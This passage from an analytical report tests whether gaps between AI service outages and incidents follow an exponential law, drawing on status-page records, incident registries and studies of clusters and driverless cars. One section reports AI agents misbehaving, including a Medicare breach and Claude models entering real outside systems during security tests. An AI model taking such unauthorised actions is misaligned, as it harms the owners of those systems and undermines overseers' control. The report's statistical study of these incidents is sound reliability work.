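Collecting more than 100 gaps under constant conditions is hard. At one incident a week, 120 gaps take more than two years, and a developer that releases a version every quarter will have changed the weights about nine times by then. To test the first-failure law, one developer with four releases a year would need at least 30 years to collect 120 first incidents. A regulator could collect enough within about a year by pooling data from 30 developers, but differences between their failure rates would distort the result.

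### The pattern each model predicts

Several models give exponential gaps between incidents, so the analyst has to compare them on more than one feature. The table covers a single fleet unless otherwise noted. "Merged" means failures set off by one event count as one incident.

| Model | First-failure law | Coefficient of variation of gaps | Index of dispersion of counts | Alignment with releases |
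|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components in equilibrium | Exponential | About 1 | About 1, except over periods comparable to a component's life | None |
| New components that age | Weibull, often with a shape other than 1 | About 1 while the rate changes little | Above 1 if windows span a large change in the rate | The same rise or fall after each release, if a release resets the components' ages |
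| Common shocks at random times | Exponential, with a lower rate than under independence | 1 merged, above 1 unmerged | 1 merged, possibly very large unmerged | None, unless releases cause the shocks |
| Fixed shared rate, unknown in advance | Exponential for one fleet, with a longer tail across fleets | 1 for one fleet, above 1 across fleets | 1 for one fleet, rising with window length across fleets | A step at each release, if each version has its own rate |
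| Changing shared rate | Longer tail than exponential | Above 1 if spells outlast the gaps | Rises until windows are much longer than the spells | Steps at releases, if releases cause the changes |
| Contagion | Exponential, if there are no recent failures at the start | Above 1 if it spreads fast, near 1 if it spreads slowly | Rises until windows are much longer than the bursts | None; bursts follow earlier incidents |

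## What the records of AI incidents and outages show

AI companies keep much better records of when their services go down than of when their models misbehave. Outages, in which users get errors or no response, happen every week, and companies usually log them the same day on public status pages. Harmful behaviour by a model, such as an agent entering a system without permission, is rarer, and developers may not find it until weeks later. Only the outage records are long enough for a useful test of the exponential law. But most outages start in the computers and software around a model, so their records provide little evidence about failures that come from shared weights.

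### The gaps between outages

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight services run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, using the companies' own reports up to 31 August 2024. It gives the mean and median gap between incidents for each service, which allows a rough test of whether the gaps are exponentially distributed. If they are, the median is ln 2, or about 0.69, times the mean.

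| Service | Mean gap (days) | Median gap (days) | Median ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 5.64 | 1.99 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT | 4.01 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| DALL·E | 18.24 | 4.63 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI Playground | 39.93 | 16.80 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic API | 5.22 | 2.09 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 4.79 | 1.74 | 0.36 |
| Anthropic Console | 5.73 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
| Character.AI | 8.74 | 3.94 | 0.45 |

All eight ratios are below 0.69, the value expected for exponential gaps. In a sample of n exponential gaps, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.72/√n. The services have between about 30 and 230 gaps each, so their ratios are roughly two to seven standard errors too low. One incident often affects several services, so the eight results are not independent, but a single exponential law clearly does not describe the gaps.

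A Weibull law with shape 0.6 has the same ratio as Claude's gaps and a coefficient of variation of about 1.8. Chu and colleagues also report that 35 per cent of gaps across Anthropic's services were shorter than a day and 79 per cent were shorter than a week. With Anthropic's average gap, this Weibull law gives 38 and 78 per cent, while the exponential law gives 17 and 74 per cent. The exponential law therefore predicts only about half the recorded share of gaps shorter than a day. For the other services, the matching Weibull shapes range from about 0.5 to 0.75.

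Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were much more common on weekdays than at weekends, and they peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. This pattern is too regular to explain the irregular gaps between incidents. If Claude had a constant incident rate on weekdays, no incidents at weekends and the same mean gap, the coefficient of variation of the gaps would be at most 1.02.

Slow changes in the incident rate explain the short gaps between incidents better than duplicate reports do. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI's weekly incident counts were positively correlated with the counts up to 12 weeks earlier, and Anthropic's with those up to seven weeks earlier. A Poisson process with a constant rate has no such correlations. Duplicate reports, filed within hours of each other, could produce short gaps but not correlations over several weeks. A steady rise in the rate could produce both,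 and so could long periods of more or fewer incidents.

The underlying dates are public in *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), so an analyst could also test whether the gaps between them are exponentially distributed after accounting for the changing rate.

### How far the rate has changed

*FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) counted the incident reports again in January 2025. Anthropic's total had risen from 141 to 225 in a little over four months. The average gap between its reports was 3.7 days up to August 2024 and 1.6 days afterwards. At a constant rate, about 45 of the 225 reports would have fallen in the later period. The actual number was 84, which is more than six standard deviations higher. OpenAI's average gap shortened from 3.6 days to 2.7, a change small enough to be due to chance.

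Microsoft's records show a larger jump in incidents. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at the company from June 2020 to February 2024. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the number of incidents was nearly ten times as high as in the GPT-3.5 period. They attribute the increase to millions of new users.

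The most widely reported figures come from Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects complaints from users. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* reports that the company counted six "high-signal disruption days" across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the first quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. That difference is far too large for a constant rate, but Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days and the other three services for 12. If those three also accounted for all six days in 2025, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would happen by chance about one time in four at a constant rate.

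Ookla's definition also makes a growing service look worse. A day counts if complaints exceed ten times the service's own median. According to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, Claude had almost no complaints in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. If the median covers the whole period, the quiet months lower Claude's threshold, and an outage of the same length is more likely to cross it once Claude has more users. ICT Business also reports that Claude's disruptions clustered around surges in demand and the release of new models, as they would if releases changed the failure rate. The rate did not rise for every service, since ChatGPT's typical daily complaints fell by almost half between April 2025 and April 2026.

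Rates of disruption have also fallen within months. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's API was available about 99.05 per cent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which means about 20 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 99.5 per cent, or about 11 hours of disruption, for the 90 days to early September.

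Notebookcheck also counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's status page in July 2026 and 19 in August. If incidents were a Poisson process with a constant rate, a difference this large would occur about 3 per cent of the time. If each pair of entries had a single cause, it would occur about 10 per cent of the time, so the strength of the evidence for a change in the rate depends on how many entries describe the same event.

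### Duplicate reports and missing causes

The largest outage registry is the AI Incident and Disruption Archive (AIDA), which covers 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu (2026, *AIDA*), who is not the Wu who wrote on renewal processes, built it to study how outages affect cryptocurrency traders. The sources include status pages, engineers' reports, outage-tracking sites and news stories, so the same outage often appears several times. The Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets for a single outage on 10 July 2026. After Wu merged reports that matched in time and in the part of the service affected, Anthropic's 1,529 reports became 727 incidents and OpenAI's 1,299 became 650.

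Duplicate reports could make a Poisson process look heavily clustered. If the duplicates have almost the same timestamp as the first report, the extremal-index formula gives the gaps between reports a coefficient of variation of 1.8 for Anthropic and 1.7 for OpenAI, even if the gaps between incidents are exponentially distributed. An analyst who used the raw reports could mistake this clustering for contagion.

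The merged incidents average about one a day for each company, a higher rate than in the earlier data, though AIDA draws on sources beyond the companies' status pages. The dates seem to match real interruptions. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of Ethereum addresses releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, while programs already running traded as usual.

AIDA merges reports by time rather than root cause, so one faulty component that fails on Monday and again on Thursday appears as two incidents. Outsiders could do little better, because 95 per cent of the companies' status reports give no root cause. Among disruptions with a stated cause, Wu attributes 27 per cent to cloud providers, 20 per cent to deployments or configuration changes, 19 per cent to overload, 15 per cent to software bugs and 14 per cent to network routing.

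Researchers on two studies inside Microsoft had access to engineers' notes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified all 156 high-severity incidents on one platform from April to June 2025. About 60 per cent were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs a model to produce its answers, and these were mostly timeouts or shortages of computing resources. Another 20 per cent came from infrastructure problems such as faulty machines, 16 per cent from model configuration and 4 per cent from operations. Chen and colleagues used different categories and attributed 27.2 per cent of serious incidents to infrastructure, 24.5 per cent to configuration and 21.5 per cent to code bugs.

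Neither study has a category for flaws in a model's weights. The closest category is what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, in which the service runs but its output is bad. It made up 14.5 per cent of serious incidents, though some of those came from broken content filters or faulty chips. Automatic monitors also detect a smaller share of incidents in generative AI services. People reported 38.3 per cent of those incidents, compared with 13.7 per cent for Microsoft's other cloud services. The recorded start of a generative AI incident may therefore be the time when somebody complained.

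### Outages that happen together

One fault often disrupts several services. Of Anthropic's 104 incidents, 56 (54 per cent) affected all three of its services, while 9 of OpenAI's 335 (3 per cent) affected all four. Chu and colleagues report higher figures, 71.79 per cent for Anthropic and 8.20 per cent for OpenAI, because they count an incident once for every service it affected.

The two ways of counting serve different purposes, as the beta and alpha factors do in nuclear engineering. A customer who uses only Anthropic's API wants to know how many of that API's incidents also hit the other services, and 56 of 76 did. An engineer who must respond to each incident needs the lower figure. Adding the three services' incident counts gives 234, more than twice the true number, because shared incidents are counted more than once. Assuming independence leads to the same error when there are common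 shocks.

At Microsoft, 150 of the 156 incidents affected a single endpoint, an address through which customers reach a model. Ranganathan and colleagues take this as a sign of effective containment. But if each of the six wider incidents had hit ten endpoints, those six would account for 60 of 210 endpoint failures, or 29 per cent.

The evidence for common causes is weaker between companies. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different providers' outages. ChatGPT and Claude had outages on the same day seven times, whereas at ChatGPT's overall outage rate, only about three of Claude's 29 outage days would be expected to coincide by chance. Working hours could explain much of the excess. If both services had outages only on weekdays, the expected number would be 4.5, and seven or more would not be unusual.

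On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were down at the same time, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called unusual. Anthropic's main incident lasted from 13:26 to 16:16 UTC, OpenAI's problems began at about 14:43, and parts of Grok were down for about three and a half hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Notebookcheck found no entry in Microsoft's official history for the cloud service fault that many reports blamed.

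The outages of 3 September could have been independent and overlapped by chance. Over 666 days, AIDA records 838 hours of disruption for Anthropic, 887 for OpenAI and 234 for Grok's developer. These totals count only disruptions of the developers' services that lasted between an hour and a day, which averaged 2.8, 5.1 and 3.8 hours respectively. If the three companies' disruptions were independent, all three would overlap about once every three years, and the chance of at least one such overlap in the period would be about 43 per cent. Outages are concentrated in American working hours, which makes overlaps more likely. But the outages of 3 September were larger than most, so the coincidence is more surprising than this calculation suggests. SpaceXAI also apologised to "impacted compute partners", so some companies outside SpaceXAI depended on the Memphis centre. Xinhua found no public confirmation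 that OpenAI's or Anthropic's outage had the same cause.

AI companies share some causes of disruption. More than a quarter of the disruptions with a stated cause in AIDA began at a cloud provider. When Amazon's cloud service had a major fault on 20 October 2025, Downdetector received more than 315,000 complaints in the United States. If two AI services use the same cloud, a customer who pays for both as a precaution has less protection than if the services failed independently.

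### Harmful behaviour by AI agents

The records of harmful behaviour are much thinner. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These dates suggest a burst, but the strength of the evidence depends partly on when OpenAI began to look for such cases. At a constant rate, the chance of ten or more of the 19 falling in those two months would be about 0.2 per cent if the record began on 1 January, and about 4 per cent if it effectively began on 1 April.

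Late discovery can produce the same pattern. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a case from June that the Australian government did not hear about until September. One of Anthropic's cases, from July, took two months to detect and report. If the delay between an incident and its disclosure were exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, only 37 per cent of the incidents from the previous 60 days would be known on any given date. A list that ends in October would have too few cases from August and September even if the incident rate had never changed.

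The number of failures in Anthropic's disclosures depends on what counts as one incident. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. It explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Merging incidents with the same root cause leaves one event and no gaps between failures, while counting them separately gives three gaps, all from a period when every such test carried an unusual risk.

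The misconfiguration was a shared cause, but it did not make the models fail at the same moment, because each incident also needed a test in which a model acted on the connection. In effect, the misconfiguration raised a shared failure rate while it lasted. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension should have abruptly lowered the rate of such incidents.

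OpenAI's 19 cases give at most 18 gaps, which is too few to rule out pronounced busy and quiet spells. If the list mixes several models, or tests with customer use, the gaps can also look irregular for the same reason as the gaps between failures in Proschan's aircraft data.

Public databases have more cases but mix even more systems. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed the AI Incident Database when it had more than 750 incidents from across the AI industry. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* covers only disclosed events that involved an AI agent and keeps one permanent record for each. This avoids the duplicates that inflate outage data, but a test would also need the date of each event, the model version and the amount of use.

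### Computing clusters and driverless cars

Large computing clusters have longer failure records than AI agents do. *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2006) analysed 23,000 failures over nine years at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The times between failures fitted a Weibull distribution well, with a falling hazard and a shape parameter of 0.7 to 0.8, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.3 to 1.5. The same pattern held for whole systems as well as single machines, although a whole system has many components and might be expected to follow Drenick's theorem. In the early years of one cluster, more than 30 per cent of the gaps between failures were zero because several machines had failed at once.

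Clusters that train AI models are closer to a strict series system, because a training job usually stops if any of its chips fails. Kokolis and colleagues (2025) studied 11 months of records from Meta in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*. Jobs on eight chips ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 chips ran for 7.9 hours. The larger jobs used 128 times as many chips and failed about 145 times as often, roughly as expected if chips fail independently. This is weak evidence of independence, because the expected ratio would still be 126 if a tenth of each chip's failures came from shocks that hit every chip in the job at once.

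Driverless cars resemble an AI fleet more closely, since many vehicles run the same software in different places. Marshall (2022), in *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco*, reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped over 90 minutes one night in June 2022, after they lost contact with a company server they shared. A log of stopped cars would have nearly 60 entries for that night, all with the same cause.

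A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 disrupted Waymo's driverless taxis by darkening traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a member of staff to confirm that it is safe to go. These requests are normally scattered, but during the power cut so many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. The cars already ran the same software, but they stopped together only when the power cut affected many of them at once and overloaded the support staff.
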